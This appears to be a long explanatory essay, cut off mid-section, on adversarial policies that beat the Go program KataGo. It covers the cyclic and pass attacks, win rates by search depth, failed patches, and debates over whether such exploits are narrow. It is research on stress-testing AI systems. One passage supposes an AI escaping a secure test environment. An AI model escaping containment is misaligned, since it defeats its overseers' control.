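# Are exploits of superhuman Go and game AIs narrow artifacts?

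## Go, KataGo and the attack that beats it

KataGo is an open-source program that plays the board game Go far better than any human. Its creator, David Wu, published it in 2019, and professionals and amateurs have since used it to practise against and to analyse their games. In 2022 researchers trained a second program solely to beat KataGo. Most amateurs can beat this second program, but it wins almost every game against the 2022 version of KataGo.

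Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) give the main account of the work in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*. They call the program under attack the victim and the program trained to beat it the adversary. Their strongest adversary wins by what they call the cyclic attack, in which KataGo builds a large group of stones in a closed ring, rates the group as safe, and loses all of it.

Skeptics regard the attack as a curiosity of one board game and one family of programs. Others take it as evidence that an AI system can be excellent on average, yet someone looking for a weakness can make it fail badly with few resources. Much of the dispute depends on details of the game and the program.

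### The game

Two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the crossing points of a grid, normally 19 lines by 19. Stones stay where they are placed unless they are captured. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines (diagonals do not count) form a group. An empty point directly next to a group is one of its liberties. A player who fills the last liberty of an enemy group captures the whole group and removes it from the board.

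The diagram shows part of a board. X is a black stone, O a white one, and the dots and the asterisk are empty points.

```
. O O O O O O O .
O X X X X X X X O
O X O O O O O X O
O X O . O . O X O
O X O O O O O X O
O X X X X X X X O
. O O O O * O O .
```

The twenty black stones form a single group, and its only liberty is the point marked with an asterisk. If it is White's turn, White can capture all twenty by playing there.

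The thirteen white stones inside the ring are also surrounded, and their only two liberties are the points marked with dots. Yet Black can never capture them. A black stone on either dot would capture nothing, because it would have no liberty of its own and White would still have the other dot. Players call such enclosed points eyes, and a group with two eyes is permanently alive. A surrounded group that cannot make two eyes is dead unless it can first capture some of the stones around it. Both sides treat a dead group as lost, even while its stones remain on the board. A ring like the black one is therefore safe if it can capture what it encloses, make eyes elsewhere, or break out. Otherwise it is in a race that depends on how many liberties each side has left.

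A player may pass instead of placing a stone, and two passes in a row end the game. Each player scores the area they occupy and surround, White gets extra points for moving second (6.5 in these experiments), and the higher score wins. The superko rule forbids moves that recreate an earlier position. A much weaker player can start with extra stones as a handicap. The researchers' first exploit, the pass attack, depended on the rule about passing. The cyclic attack wins by capturing stones and doesn't depend on that rule.

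### How KataGo chooses a move

KataGo combines a neural network with a procedure for looking ahead. Given a board position, the network's policy head assigns a probability to each possible next move, and its value head estimates the chance of winning. The network's other outputs, such as a prediction of who will own each point at the end of the game, only help it learn faster.

KataGo looks ahead using Monte Carlo tree search, which starts from the current position and grows a tree of possible continuations, one position at a time. The number of visits is the number of positions it examines before a move. With a single visit, KataGo does no search and plays straight from the policy head.

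On each visit the search walks down the tree from the current position until it steps off the edge of what it has already explored. There it adds the new position and asks the network to evaluate it. At every branching point where it is KataGo's turn, the walk takes the move with the highest value of

V + α · P · √(N − 1) / (1 + n)

V is the average evaluation of all positions explored so far beneath that move, and P is the probability that the policy head gives it. N is the number of positions explored beneath the branching point, n is the number explored beneath the move, and α is a constant. The first term favours moves that have led to good positions so far. The second term, which shrinks as n grows, favours moves that have a high P and have been explored little. At the opponent's turns, the walk instead selects for the move that is worst for KataGo. Once the visits run out, KataGo chooses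 a move, strongly favouring the one that the search explored most.

KataGo trains by playing games against copies of itself, using the same tree search to select moves. The policy head learns to imitate the search's move choices, and the value head learns to predict who won. A better network improves the search, which then produces better training data. The version that Wang and colleagues attacked, which they label Latest, was trained on about 57 million such games. They estimate that this took at least 15,881 days of computing on a V100, a graphics processor common in data centres. The games cover an enormous range of positions, but all of them arise from KataGo playing itself, and large closed rings are rare among them.

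### How strong it is

Even without search, Latest plays at about the level of a weak professional. Wang and colleagues estimate its rating at about 2,740 on the Elo scale of a public ranking of Go professionals, where the best human was rated 3,845 at the time. (On an Elo scale, a lead of 400 points means winning about ten games in eleven.) With eight visits per move, it ranks among the world's top 500 players, and with 512 its rating rises to roughly 4,500. Wang and colleagues estimate that superhuman play starts at about 128 visits. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up by an overlapping team, sets the threshold at 64.

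These numbers are estimates, not results of matches against people. They start from another program, ELF OpenGo, which won all twenty of its games against four top-30 professionals, and extend through several generations of KataGo by assuming that strength carries over from one pairing to the next. The cyclic attack is an exception to that assumption, since the adversary beats KataGo but loses to amateurs, so the exact threshold is uncertain. This matters little here because most of the important tests gave KataGo 4,096 visits or more.

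Later results against humans support this. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, played a three-game match against KataGo in Seoul, receiving a two-stone handicap in each game, worth about 18 points. He asked for the handicap because "humans simply cannot beat AI in an even game", as Son quotes him in *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo*. He lost the first game. He won the second by 4.5 points, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match*, so KataGo had made up most of the handicap. He won the third by 11.5 points but said afterwards that he still could not be confident of beating KataGo consistently at that handicap, according to The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026). Korea JoongAng Daily says KataGo reportedly examines 26,000 variations in 20 seconds, so a few thousand visits per move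 is a modest setting by current standards.

### The attack on the board

A Go expert on Wang and colleagues' team analyzed one game in detail. KataGo played Black with 1,600 visits per move, and the adversary played White.

White's opening moves were odd and plainly inferior. Before move 10 KataGo, playing Black, already estimated its chance of winning at over 90%, and the expert agreed that a strong human would have a large advantage from there. At move 20 White began to build a small group in one quarter of the board, in a shape that players normally consider dead. Elsewhere White kept close to the edge, on the second and third lines, and KataGo took control of the centre. The expert suspected that this helps the attack later, because KataGo leaves many of White's moves unanswered in an area where it is already strong.

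At move 74 White started to bring the "dead" stones back into play. For more than a hundred moves it slowly closed in on the black stones in the top left, which had meanwhile grown into a cyclic group, one that loops around the small white group and connects to itself. The white stones inside were much weaker than those in the diagram above, but they only had to survive longer than the black ring, so they did not need two eyes.

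Up to move 189, Black could still have rescued the ring and won by a huge margin. The expert judged that any human at KataGo's usual level would find the rescue at once, and that someone who had played for only a few months might find it too. Black played elsewhere, and after move 189 it could no longer save the ring, though the game continued for another 109 moves.

In a typical game of this kind, KataGo's value head puts KataGo's chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, then the estimate collapses, often only one move before the capture. In some games it swings between near-certain victory and near-certain defeat before it settles. The adversary's estimates of the same games change much more gradually and are less confident.

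The expert also looked at ten games that the adversary lost. In all ten, the adversary had built the ring or was one stone short of it. In four, it could have captured the ring but failed to, partly because it predicted that KataGo would not defend. In the other six, KataGo broke out of the encirclement. This might mean that KataGo had detected the danger, but a player with a large lead would also be expected to make such moves to tidy up the game.

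The adversary gives away most of the board to set up a single capture, so its games rarely end close. In the sample games against KataGo at 4,096 visits on the researchers' website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, most of the adversary's wins are by more than 100 points, and its two losses are by 155.5 and 231.5. The attack also needs space, and on boards smaller than 12 by 12 the adversary does not form the ring and does not win.

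### Win rates at different amounts of search

Wang and colleagues ran the adversary at 600 visits per move and varied KataGo's visits. Some games used a patched KataGo, which cannot pass early and is therefore immune to the pass attack.

| KataGo's visits per move | Version | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | patched | 1,048 | 100% |
| 1 (no search) | original | 1,000 | 100% |
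| 4,096 | patched | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 4,096 | original | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1,000,000 | original | 50 | 82% |
| 10,000,000 | original | 50 | 72% |

The rows for the original version show that the adversary does not exploit a side effect of the patch, even though the researchers trained it against the patched version.

The last two rows call for some caution. Fifty games is a small sample, and the 95% confidence interval around 72% runs from roughly 57% to 84%, overlapping widely with the interval around 82%. The researchers also split KataGo's search over many parallel threads to finish the games in reasonable time, using 10 threads at a million visits and 1,024 at ten million. At a fixed number of visits, more threads tend to make the program somewhat weaker. Still, KataGo lost most of the games even at ten million visits, which would take more than an hour per move on a high-end home computer.

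### Why more search helps only in part

With unlimited search, KataGo would play perfectly because it could follow every line to the end of the game. Real searches stop far short of that and rely on evaluations from the same network that misjudges the ring. If the value head rates the ring as safe in every position the search reaches, averaging ten thousand of those ratings doesn't correct the error. The error shows up only when some line in the tree reaches the capture, or gets close enough for the network's rating to change. The policy head delays this because it directs visits toward moves it assigns a high probability, and a move that rescues an apparently safe group is unlikely to be one of them.

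Wang and colleagues tested how well longer searches correct the mistake. They took ten games that KataGo had lost to an earlier, less trained adversary while using 1,600 visits per move, and had it search again from the last position in each game where it could still have won. It found a winning move in two of the ten positions with 5,000 visits, in five with 50,000, and in eight with 500,000. This is a real improvement, and searches of this length are practical for a serious user.

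But the adversary adapted when the researchers trained it against victims with more search. They compared 25 wins by the earlier adversary over a low-search KataGo with 25 wins by the final one over KataGo at ten million visits. On average, the capture came 6.4 moves after KataGo's last chance to save the game in the first set and 8.4 moves after it in the second. Each extra move of depth multiplies the number of possible continuations, and the expert also found the positions in the second set more complicated. When the researchers gave KataGo a billion visits on five positions from games it had lost at a million, it chose a losing move in all five.

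The fall from 97% to 72% is not a clean measure of KataGo's improving judgement, because some of the adversary's losses come from its own bad predictions. The adversary plans its moves as if KataGo did not search at all, which becomes less accurate the more KataGo searches. In a test where an earlier version of the adversary fully simulated KataGo's search instead, it won every game. Such simulation takes far too much computation at high visit counts, so nobody knows how much of the decline it would undo there.

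### Timeline

- November 2022: Wang and colleagues release the first version of their paper, which centres on the pass attack.
- December 2022: They disclose the cyclic attack, according to *Beyond the Board* (2024), an article from the research organisation FAR.AI. In the middle of the month Wu starts to feed cyclic positions into KataGo's training, at first in about 0.08% of its self-play games.
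- July 2023: The paper appears at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. By this time newer KataGo networks withstand the original adversary almost completely, but a retrained one again wins close to half of its games at 4,096 visits.
- December 2023: KataGo's strongest network of this date later loses to another newly trained cyclic adversary, in 65% of games at 4,096 visits and 27% at 65,536, as *Beyond the Board* reports.
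- June 2024: Tseng and colleagues publish tests of three kinds of defense, none of which holds against a freshly trained attacker. The newest KataGo network in their tests dates from May 2024 and loses 56% of its games at 65,536 visits. Those win rates do not automatically carry over to later networks.
- July 2026: Shin Jin-seo beats KataGo by two games to one with his two-stone handicap.

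## What it means to call an exploit a narrow artifact

Skeptics and their opponents agree that the adversary is not the better Go player and beats KataGo by exploiting a flaw. They disagree on how much one can infer from that flaw about other positions, programs and kinds of AI.

### Telling an exploit from better play

The evidence for an exploit is that the results are non-transitive, meaning they form a loop, as in rock-paper-scissors. The adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats the strongest humans, and amateurs beat the adversary.

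Wang and colleagues look for such a loop before they call something an attack. Beating KataGo with little training compute would not be enough to qualify, because a more efficient training method might produce a stronger player with a fraction of the compute KataGo used. That player would also beat everyone KataGo beats. A player that depends on one opponent's weakness has no such advantage over opponents who don't share the weakness.

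Elo ratings show roughly how large the loop is. A win rate of 97.3% corresponds to a lead of about 620 points. KataGo's estimated rating is already about 4,500 at 512 visits, so its losses at 4,096 visits would put the adversary above 5,100. The best human, at 3,845, should then beat the adversary at most about once in 1,500 games. But most amateurs beat it, which would put it below the weak professionals at around 2,740. The two estimates differ by more than 2,300 points, so no single rating can fit both.

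Even people who knew the game misjudged this at first. *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, a February 2023 post on the discussion forum LessWrong, recounts that its writer had thought it obvious that the adversary was a strong general player and that no human could copy it. Both assumptions turned out to be wrong.

In the comments on the same post, originally titled *Go has been un-solved*, one person compared the search for the exploit to ordinary chess preparation. Anyone due to play the grandmaster Magnus Carlsen would study his games with a computer, the commenter argued, and if the computer found a refutation of an opening he liked, the player who used the refutation would still have beaten him. Another commenter answered that the case becomes borderline if the challenger can query a simulator of Carlsen millions of times.

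Non-transitivity comes in degrees. Suppose a grandmaster rated 150 points below Carlsen would normally score about 30% against him, and preparation raises this to 55%. A rating based on those results alone would be about 185 points too high for the grandmaster. This may well create a small loop, in which the grandmaster beats Carlsen but loses to players ranked between them, who in turn lose to Carlsen. The preparation also works only for someone who already plays nearly as well as Carlsen.

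The commenter who defended preparation expected that only another elite grandmaster could exploit any real flaw in Carlsen's play. The commenter also imagined two silly opening moves that gave Carlsen a stroke, and agreed that winning this way would not count as beating him. The cyclic attack is closer to the second case, because a player who is bad at Go can carry it out. Carlsen would also change his openings after a loss or two, whereas Wang and colleagues assume a victim that does not change between games.

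### Five ways for a flaw to be narrow

Scientific American asked whether the attack was a one-off or pointed to a fundamental weakness in KataGo and, by extension, in other seemingly superhuman systems. "One-off" can mean at least five things, and each meaning needs a different test.

| Skeptical claim | Observation that would refute it |
|---|---|
| **Odd rules.** The exploit wins only under rules that human players don't normally use. | It wins under ordinary human rules. |
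| **Privileged access.** Attackers can find the exploit only by running a copy of the victim. | Someone finds a working exploit without ever running the victim. |
| **One quirk.** The network misjudges a single kind of position, the large ring. | An exploit wins without a ring. |
| **One engine or family.** Only KataGo, or only programs built like it, have the flaw. | An exploit of the same kind beats a program outside the named group. |
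| **Patchable.** More training or a code change removes the flaw at an acceptable cost. | Attackers who train afresh against the patched program still beat it cheaply. |

The claims are independent of each other, since a flaw can affect a whole family of engines and still be patchable. In the February 2023 thread, the Go paper's lead author, Tony Wang, mentioned two older weaknesses of Go programs: the ladder, a zigzag chase across the board, and Mi Yuting's Flying Dagger, a complicated opening sequence. Both were once widespread, but targeted countermeasures have since stopped people from using them to beat top programs consistently.

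If a skeptic calls an exploit narrow because it requires access to the AI's network, it matters whether that access is needed to find the exploit or to use it. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the research team, beat KataGo without a computer's help, so a player doesn't need access to use the attack. But he learned it by studying the adversary, which the team had trained with access to KataGo's network. His wins therefore don't show whether anyone could have found the attack without that access.

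A second exploit complicates the claim that KataGo has a single quirk. *Adversarial policies in Go* describes a "gift attack" that involves no ring and wins 91% of games against KataGo's December 2023 network at 512 visits. KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then needs to capture one back, but the superko rule forbids the recapture, so a dead group of the adversary's comes back to life. The researchers estimate that KataGo is superhuman at 512 visits, so it has more than one flaw at that level. Yet the attack fails at high visit counts, and it depends on superko, which some human rule sets lack. A skeptic could drop the claim about a single quirk and argue instead that this exploit depends on an unusual rule.

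The website also describes an "atari attack" as qualitatively new, although it too captures a large ring, this one with bamboo joints (two pairs of stones facing each other across a gap). Whether this is a second quirk or a variant of the first depends on how broadly one describes the first. Skeptics who hold this claim need to settle on that description before they see the next attack.

One commenter in the thread under *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* wrote that the flaw seemed to be "just a feature of katago". Another had argued much the same, citing the adversary's poor results against the engine Leela Zero. After Wang presented evidence from several other engines, that commenter retracted the claim and conceded that the flaw appeared in more or less all the top Go programs.

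David Wu, KataGo's creator, also attributed it to a family of programs: those that learn by self-play, as DeepMind's AlphaZero does, and use convolutional networks, which process the board in small groups of neighbouring points. Only a successful attack on a program that lacks one of those two features could refute his version. Wu said he had no idea how a transformer, a different type of network, would do.

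The fifth claim is the hardest to refute because, however many patches fail, the next one might work. It becomes testable once its defender names a particular patch and says how much computing an attacker may use to get around it. Stopping the old adversary proves little if a retrained one wins again, as happened in 2023.

### Three strengths of the opposing claim

People who reject the narrow reading also make claims that vary widely in strength. The weakest is that some exploit exists, which for Go almost follows from the rules. Superko keeps every game finite, and the half point in White's compensation rules out draws, so one colour must have a strategy that always wins. A perfect player would beat KataGo every time with that colour, and would win with the other colour whenever KataGo made a mistake that gave up its winning position.

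Game theorists call the relevant quantity exploitability. For a program π it is

exploitability(π) = max over σ of u(σ, π) − v

Here u(σ, π) is the average result of an opponent's strategy σ against π, with a win counting as 1 and a loss as −1, and v is the result when both sides play perfectly. If the players take each colour equally often, v is 0 and exploitability can't exceed 1. If an adversary wins 97.3% of such games, the victim's exploitability is at least 0.973 − 0.027 = 0.946.

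Almost any Go program would probably have an exploitability close to 1 against a perfect player, including programs that nobody has found a way to attack. High exploitability therefore doesn't distinguish a brittle program from one that is merely imperfect. Wang and colleagues accept that KataGo must have weak spots, since perfect play is out of reach in a game this complex, so they report how much compute the attack took as well as its win rate.

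Their result is a counterexample that refutes the general belief that superhuman skill is enough to make a system robust. It doesn't show that skilled systems usually have such flaws, or that attackers can usually find them.

A stronger claim is that exploits can be found with little compute across a family of systems. Supporting it requires measuring the compute needed to find exploits in more than one system. Training the pass-attack adversary took 20.4 V100 days, or 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo. The cyclic adversary took up to 14%, roughly 2,200 V100 days, which is a lot for an attack on a single program.

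After the researchers patched the pass attack, they considered cancelling the next training run and let it continue only because they had idle processors. The win rate jumped a few days later. Adam Gleave, one of the paper's lead authors, recounted this in the comments under *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes*, the team's July 2023 summary on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum.

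Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist, argued in the same thread that this made the exploit unusually hard to find, since attacks on image classifiers often take only seconds. He added that players had not discovered it in about six years of access to open-source engines such as Leela Zero. Another commenter guessed that 100 good players testing 1,000 ideas would have found it within ten weeks. Nobody can test that guess now, because players already know to try rings. There is much better evidence that the attack is easy to use than that it was easy to find.

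Wang and colleagues report that Timbers and colleagues (2022) trained a similar attack against a private replica of AlphaZero and won 65% of games when the replica used 800 visits. Gleave thought this was a different flaw, because a final position in an early draft of that paper didn't look like the capture of a ring. Gwern thought it sounded like the pass attack. Either way, two programs of similar design are a small sample, even of Go engines.

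The strongest claim is that capable AI is brittle in general. To support it, researchers would need to study many domains and count the systems that attackers tried and failed to break, which lists of known exploits leave out. A commenter on *I believe the security mindset is inappropriate for AI* cited attacks on digit recognizers, image networks, language models and superhuman Go programs as "plenty of evidence that we can't make ML systems robust". These examples show that attackers have beaten several kinds of system, but not that untried defenses would also fail.

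*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from FAR AI, which Gleave leads, is more careful. It raises the possibility that even superintelligent systems cannot become robust to adversaries. The Go result is a reason to take that possibility seriously, but it can't establish the general claim without an argument connecting Go to other domains.

### The "curiosity" exchange

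Several of these claims came up in the comments on the July 2023 post. One commenter found the result impressive but unsurprising, since neural networks have no useful guarantees on their worst-case performance. The commenter expected most readers either to call the result obvious or to say that a quick fix for circular groups would solve the problem.

Another commenter then took the second position, arguing that the cause was probably known, that new training would almost certainly remove it, and that the attack was therefore "a curiosity at best".

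A respondent said the commenter had conflated whether anyone will find another flaw in Go programs with whether one exists. Few people have a reason to look, so a lack of new discoveries would be weak evidence that none exists. The respondent doubted that the commenter would give 1,000-to-1 odds against a new flaw being found in 50 researcher-years, and asked for testable predictions about which systems would be free of such flaws, and by when. The respondent also suggested that in 2015 many people would have predicted that the kind of attack used on image classifiers would never work against vastly superhuman Go programs.

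The commenter responded by narrowing the claim to this one vulnerability, which looked solvable and came from a weakness in a specific type of network. In the table's terms, the narrower claim combines "patchable" with "one engine or family" and does not address other flaws. But *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* had raised a concern about other flaws, distinguishing between a program with one or two bugs that training could remove and one in which every fix leaves room for a new exploit.

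Training had not removed the vulnerability by mid-2024, when KataGo still lost most of its games to a newly trained adversary. This counts against the commenter's optimism but doesn't refute it, because the commenter set no deadline. A testable prediction would include a network, a number of visits, a training budget for the attacker, and an attacker win rate below which the flaw counts as gone.

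Gleave's recollection of early reactions to his project helps explain why the two sides failed to address each other's arguments. When he began, about half the people who gave him their opinion thought he was extremely unlikely to find such a vulnerability. The other half thought such vulnerabilities obviously existed and saw no point in demonstrating one. Both groups were usually very confident. These proportions are from memory, and he regretted not having done even an informal survey. The existence of an exploit could surprise only the first group, while the second could learn something only from how many resources it took to find, how simple it was or how many systems it worked against.

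Gleave had thought a flaw was highly likely but didn't know how hard it would be to find. An attack would have to beat KataGo's search as well as its network, and other research had found that image classifiers become more robust with more training data. After the experiments, he concluded that robustness improves less with scale than he had believed.

Gwern was among those who expected a flaw. Much like the skeptics, he considered this one highly specific to the model and possibly a product of convolutional networks, but he concluded that even a flaw confined to one model could do serious harm in some settings. An attacker with a copy of a fixed system can keep searching until something works, and a single success may be enough, for example when an AI is trying to escape a secure test environment.

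## The pass attack and the objection from unusual rules

The pass attack was the researchers' first exploit, before the cyclic attack. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) reported it in *Adversarial Policies Beat Professional-Level Go AIs*, the first version of their paper. The attack wins because KataGo ends the game too early. Many Go players dismissed it because they thought KataGo had won those games and only an unusual scoring method made them look like losses.

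### How computers and people count the board

The standard rules for computer Go, the Tromp-Taylor rules, let a program score a finished game without judging which stones are dead. After two passes, each stone still on the board scores one point for its owner. An empty intersection scores one point for a player if it connects, directly or through other empty intersections, to that player's stones but not the opponent's. If it connects to both colours, it scores for nobody. White then adds komi, the compensation for moving second.

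Human players usually stop earlier, so they don't have to capture stones that both regard as lost. After both have passed, they agree on which stones are dead, remove them and count the score. If they can't agree, they play on until the position is clear, or a referee decides.

The two methods can give opposite results. Suppose Black has a wall of 40 stones around 90 empty points. White holds the rest of the board with 70 stones, some of which seal off Black's wall from the outside. Black also has 5 stray stones in White's area, where White could easily capture them. The other 156 points are empty, and because of the stray stones, each of them touches both colours, directly or through other empty points. Komi is 7.5, one point more than in the experiments.

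| On the board | Points | Tromp-Taylor scoring | After the players remove the stray stones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black's wall | 40 | Black | Black |
| Empty points inside the wall | 90 | Black | Black |
| Stray black stones | 5 | Black | White (now empty points) |
| White's stones | 70 | White | White |
| Other empty points | 156 | nobody | White |
| **Total with komi** | | **Black 135, White 77.5** | **Black 130, White 238.5** |

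Black wins by 57.5 points on the computer's count and loses by 108.5 on the human one. White's only mistake was to pass before capturing the five stones. Capturing them first would have won the game under Tromp-Taylor rules too. It would not have lowered White's score, because a white stone inside White's own area is worth as much as the empty point it fills.

KataGo uses a modified version of these rules that makes some early passes harmless. Before counting, the program removes enemy stones from areas that are provably safe. A group is pass-alive if the opponent couldn't capture it even with unlimited moves in a row. An enclosed area is safe if only pass-alive groups border it and all but at most one of its points are next to such a group. A large open area like White's in the example would normally fail this test because many of its points aren't next to a white stone. If White kept passing,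 Black would have room to build a living group there.

### The attack

The pass adversary steers the game toward this kind of position. It secures a small corner, lets KataGo surround everything else, and scatters weak stones across KataGo's area. KataGo passes while those stones are still on the board, and the adversary ends the game by passing in reply. Against the Latest network without search, the adversary won 1,047 of 1,048 games (99.9%) after 20.4 GPU-days of training, 0.13% of KataGo's.

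Wang and colleagues examined another 250 games to see what KataGo's network predicted. KataGo passed and lost in 247 of them and won the other three, in which it didn't pass. After KataGo's final move, the network always estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5%. On average, the network predicted that KataGo would win by 134.5 points, when it was one move away from losing by 86.

The adversary's network, which has 6 blocks of layers to KataGo's 40, judged the same games well. Shortly before the end, its mean squared error on the final score was 3.18, or about two points, while KataGo's was 49,742, or about 223 points. The adversary had the advantage of training on such games, but its accuracy shows that a neural network can evaluate these positions. Wang and colleagues suspect that KataGo's network failed because the games looked so different from its self-play.

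The pass attack mostly fails once KataGo uses a little search. An adversary using 200 visits per move wins 100% of games against KataGo without search, but 15.3% when KataGo uses 8 visits. A much slower version of the adversary, which simulates KataGo's search as well as its network, wins 87.8% of games at 8 visits but only 8% at 16, and by 32 visits the attack no longer works.

The adversary in the first version of the paper still worked when KataGo searched somewhat more. Using 4,096 visits itself, it won 54% of games against KataGo at 64 visits, but it did poorly once KataGo used 128 or more, roughly where superhuman play begins. Neither pass adversary therefore had much success against a clearly superhuman opponent, so someone who cares only about superhuman systems could set the pass attack aside whatever they think of the scoring.

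Search works so well here because the mistake shows up only two moves ahead, whereas the capture in the cyclic attack is much further ahead. When a line in the search tree contains two passes in a row, the game in that line is over, and KataGo uses the actual result instead of its network's estimate. To find the mistake, the search only has to visit the position after the opponent also passes.

### Could a trivial strategy do the same?

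Because the adversary's play looks simple, Wang and colleagues wrote four fixed strategies to check whether the attack needs a trained network. Edge plays random legal moves as close to the edge of the board as it can. Spiral also plays as close to the edge as it can, but in counterclockwise order. Random plays a random legal move, and Mirror Go reflects KataGo's last move across the board's diagonal. All four pass after KataGo passes if doing so wins them the game.

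Edge did best, winning 45% of games when Latest played Black without search. None of the four worked well once Latest had 4 visits. Most of their wins came from komi, and they almost never won as Black, while the trained adversary wins with either colour, often by more than 50 points.

An older, weaker KataGo network did far worse, losing every game to both Edge and Random when it played without search. Random plays about as badly as possible, so these losses show that passing early has little to do with playing strength. But by the end of its training, the trained adversary won only about 22% of its games against this network. It had apparently specialised in the situations where Latest passes, at the expense of those where the older network passes.

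One of the paper's authors, who had little experience of Go, tried to copy the adversary by hand. He or she lost to KataGo as the team had configured it, but beat NeuralZ06, a KataGo bot on the Go server KGS that plays without search, by 18.5 points under Tromp-Taylor scoring. NeuralZ06 had the friendlyPassOk option on, which makes KataGo pass more readily when the game seems nearly over, as a courtesy to human opponents. The main experiments had this option off, so the trained adversary must be doing something there that the author didn't manage to imitate.

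### Blocking the early pass

Wang and colleagues changed KataGo's code to confirm that passing causes the losses. Their pass-alive defense sets the probability of a pass to zero after the search has finished, unless KataGo has no legal moves outside its own pass-alive territory. The defense also stops KataGo from playing inside that territory, because otherwise it might fill its own liberties there and eventually lose the stones around it.

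The pass adversary lost all 1,600 of its evaluation games against the defended version.

The fix has drawbacks. It depends on Go knowledge that the researchers wrote in by hand, and KataGo now plays on in games that are plainly won or lost, which frustrates human opponents. Wang and colleagues also identify a weakness of the fix in positions called seki, where two enemy groups share their remaining liberties and whoever fills one of them loses their own group. Both players normally leave these liberties empty, but a player who isn't allowed to pass may run out of other moves and have to fill one.

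### The Go players' objection

*Potential rank inflation on OGS* (2022), a thread on the forum of the Online Go Server (OGS), began with a worry that players would use the trick to raise their ranks. Others reassured the poster by pointing out that all the rule sets on the server include a phase for removing dead stones, and one player reported that the server scored a sample game correctly under Chinese rules. The same player argued that the researchers hadn't really beaten KataGo: "they just beat the server, or the ruleset". In the player's view, the researchers might as well have trained a bot against a KataGo that can't pass and eventually fills in its own eyes. The player added that making KataGo capture every dead stone before passing would be easy but no fun for its human opponents.

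A moderator on the forum recalled that a couple of years earlier, a cheat had found a way to make a bot on the server pass too early and had used it on several accounts. The moderator shut the bots down until someone fixed them, which turned out to be fairly easy. So a bot had lost games by passing early even on a server where players remove dead stones. The moderator withheld the technical details, though, and the cause may have been quite different from KataGo's.

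The dispute continued in a LessWrong discussion with the same title as the paper, *Adversarial Policies Beat Professional-Level Go AIs*. One commenter argued that KataGo's developers had built it for human users, so KataGo was right to play by human conventions, and the result was a success for alignment (getting an AI to do what people want). Another replied that KataGo trains under a variety of rules, including a version of those used in the experiment. The first commenter later added a note that the situation was less clear-cut than it had seemed.

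One of the paper's authors replied to the objection that KataGo's network receives the current rules as input, so it has the information it needs to adapt its play. None of the area-scoring rules that KataGo has ever supported would have given it the win in the sample games. The network also learns to imitate KataGo's search, which avoids the early pass, so the author considered passing early a failure that KataGo "was trained to avoid".

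Another participant accepted most of this but not the last step. Training could in principle have taught the network about such positions, but nobody had set it up to produce them, and they may have been too rare to learn from. The participant compared KataGo to a driver on a road full of lifelike models of children and a few real children. A tired driver would eventually hit a real child, but this wouldn't prove that driving lessons should cover such roads. Preparing KataGo for these positions might make it weaker elsewhere, or so cautious about passing that it annoyed people. The participant gave no measurement of either effect.

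### Was KataGo playing by these rules?

The players are right that the attack depends on the scoring. If both sides removed dead stones by agreement, KataGo would win the sample games easily. The author's remark about supported rules doesn't change this, because it covers only area scoring, which counts both stones and surrounded points. KataGo also supports territory scoring, which includes a clean-up phase for dead stones, and one commenter suggested adding that phase to the Chinese rules as a remedy. The test for odd rules is whether an exploit wins under ordinary human rules. The pass attack does not, so by this test it remains a narrow artifact.

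But that doesn't mean KataGo made no mistake. Wang and colleagues chose the modified Tromp-Taylor rules partly because no other configuration was more common in KataGo's training. Wu estimated privately that these rules made up a few percent of the training data, or as much as 10 to 20% counting variants that differ only in details such as ko and self-capture. Even 2% of 57 million games would be more than a million games. The researchers had also switched off KataGo's features for human-style play, so those features can't explain its early passes.

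KataGo's behaviour with search is even better evidence. With the same network and rules, KataGo no longer falls for the trick when it uses a few dozen visits of search. If it passed early as a deliberate concession to human habits, looking two moves ahead would give it no reason to stop. The network's forecast of a 134.5-point win is wrong under these rules, and looks like a human count of the board, in which the stray stones are removed.

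The participant with the driving analogy was probably right that the network makes this error because the situation is rare, but the error is still a failure, since attackers look for rare situations. According to a comment in the same discussion, Wu was untroubled by the attack because it arises only in artificial situations and search almost completely fixes it. That view seems reasonable for ordinary users, since few people run KataGo with so little search.

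### Why the objection does not reach the cyclic attack

The researchers trained the cyclic adversary against versions of KataGo with the early pass already blocked, so it had to win some other way.

Captures happen during play, under a rule that human players also use. The captured stones leave the board at once, so nobody has to decide after the game whether they were dead. The defended KataGo also keeps playing until it has no moves left outside its secure territory, which should leave little difference between human and computer counting. Most of the sample wins are by more than 100 points, so a different komi wouldn't change the winner of those games.

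The cyclic adversary wins about as often when KataGo is allowed to pass, so neither the ban on passing nor the ban's weakness in seki can account for KataGo's losses. This answers the objection that the adversary may have been exploiting the ban, which makes KataGo resemble the crippled opponent that the player on the OGS forum had imagined.

This answered some of the critics directly. The person who started the OGS thread had agreed that the pass attack was not really a win and had wished for a "true" adversarial attack, but doubted that one was possible. On 30 November 2022 the poster added an update about a new version of the paper with "much better adversarial attacks". On LessWrong, a commenter who looked at one of the new games saw KataGo make a very serious blunder and thought that this settled the concern about winning on a technicality. The paper's author had already written in the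 same discussion that early results from attacks without "weird rule technicalities" suggested a more general problem.

The objection from unusual rules still has some force against the later gift attack, which relies on the superko rule. It would also apply to DeepMind's attack on its AlphaZero replica if, as Gwern suspected, that attack depended on passing.

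## The objection from gray-box access

The cyclic attack uses only legal moves, but the researchers found it by training an adversary that could check how KataGo's network would respond to any position. No tournament player gets that access. Skeptics argue that the result reflects this access more than any unusual weakness in KataGo.

### What the attacker can see

Researchers who study attacks on AI systems distinguish three levels of access:

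- With white-box access, an attacker can read the network's weights and calculate how each change to the input would affect the output.
- With gray-box access, an attacker can run the network on any input and read its output, but can't see the weights.
- With black-box access, an attacker sees only what the system does. In Go, that means the moves it plays.

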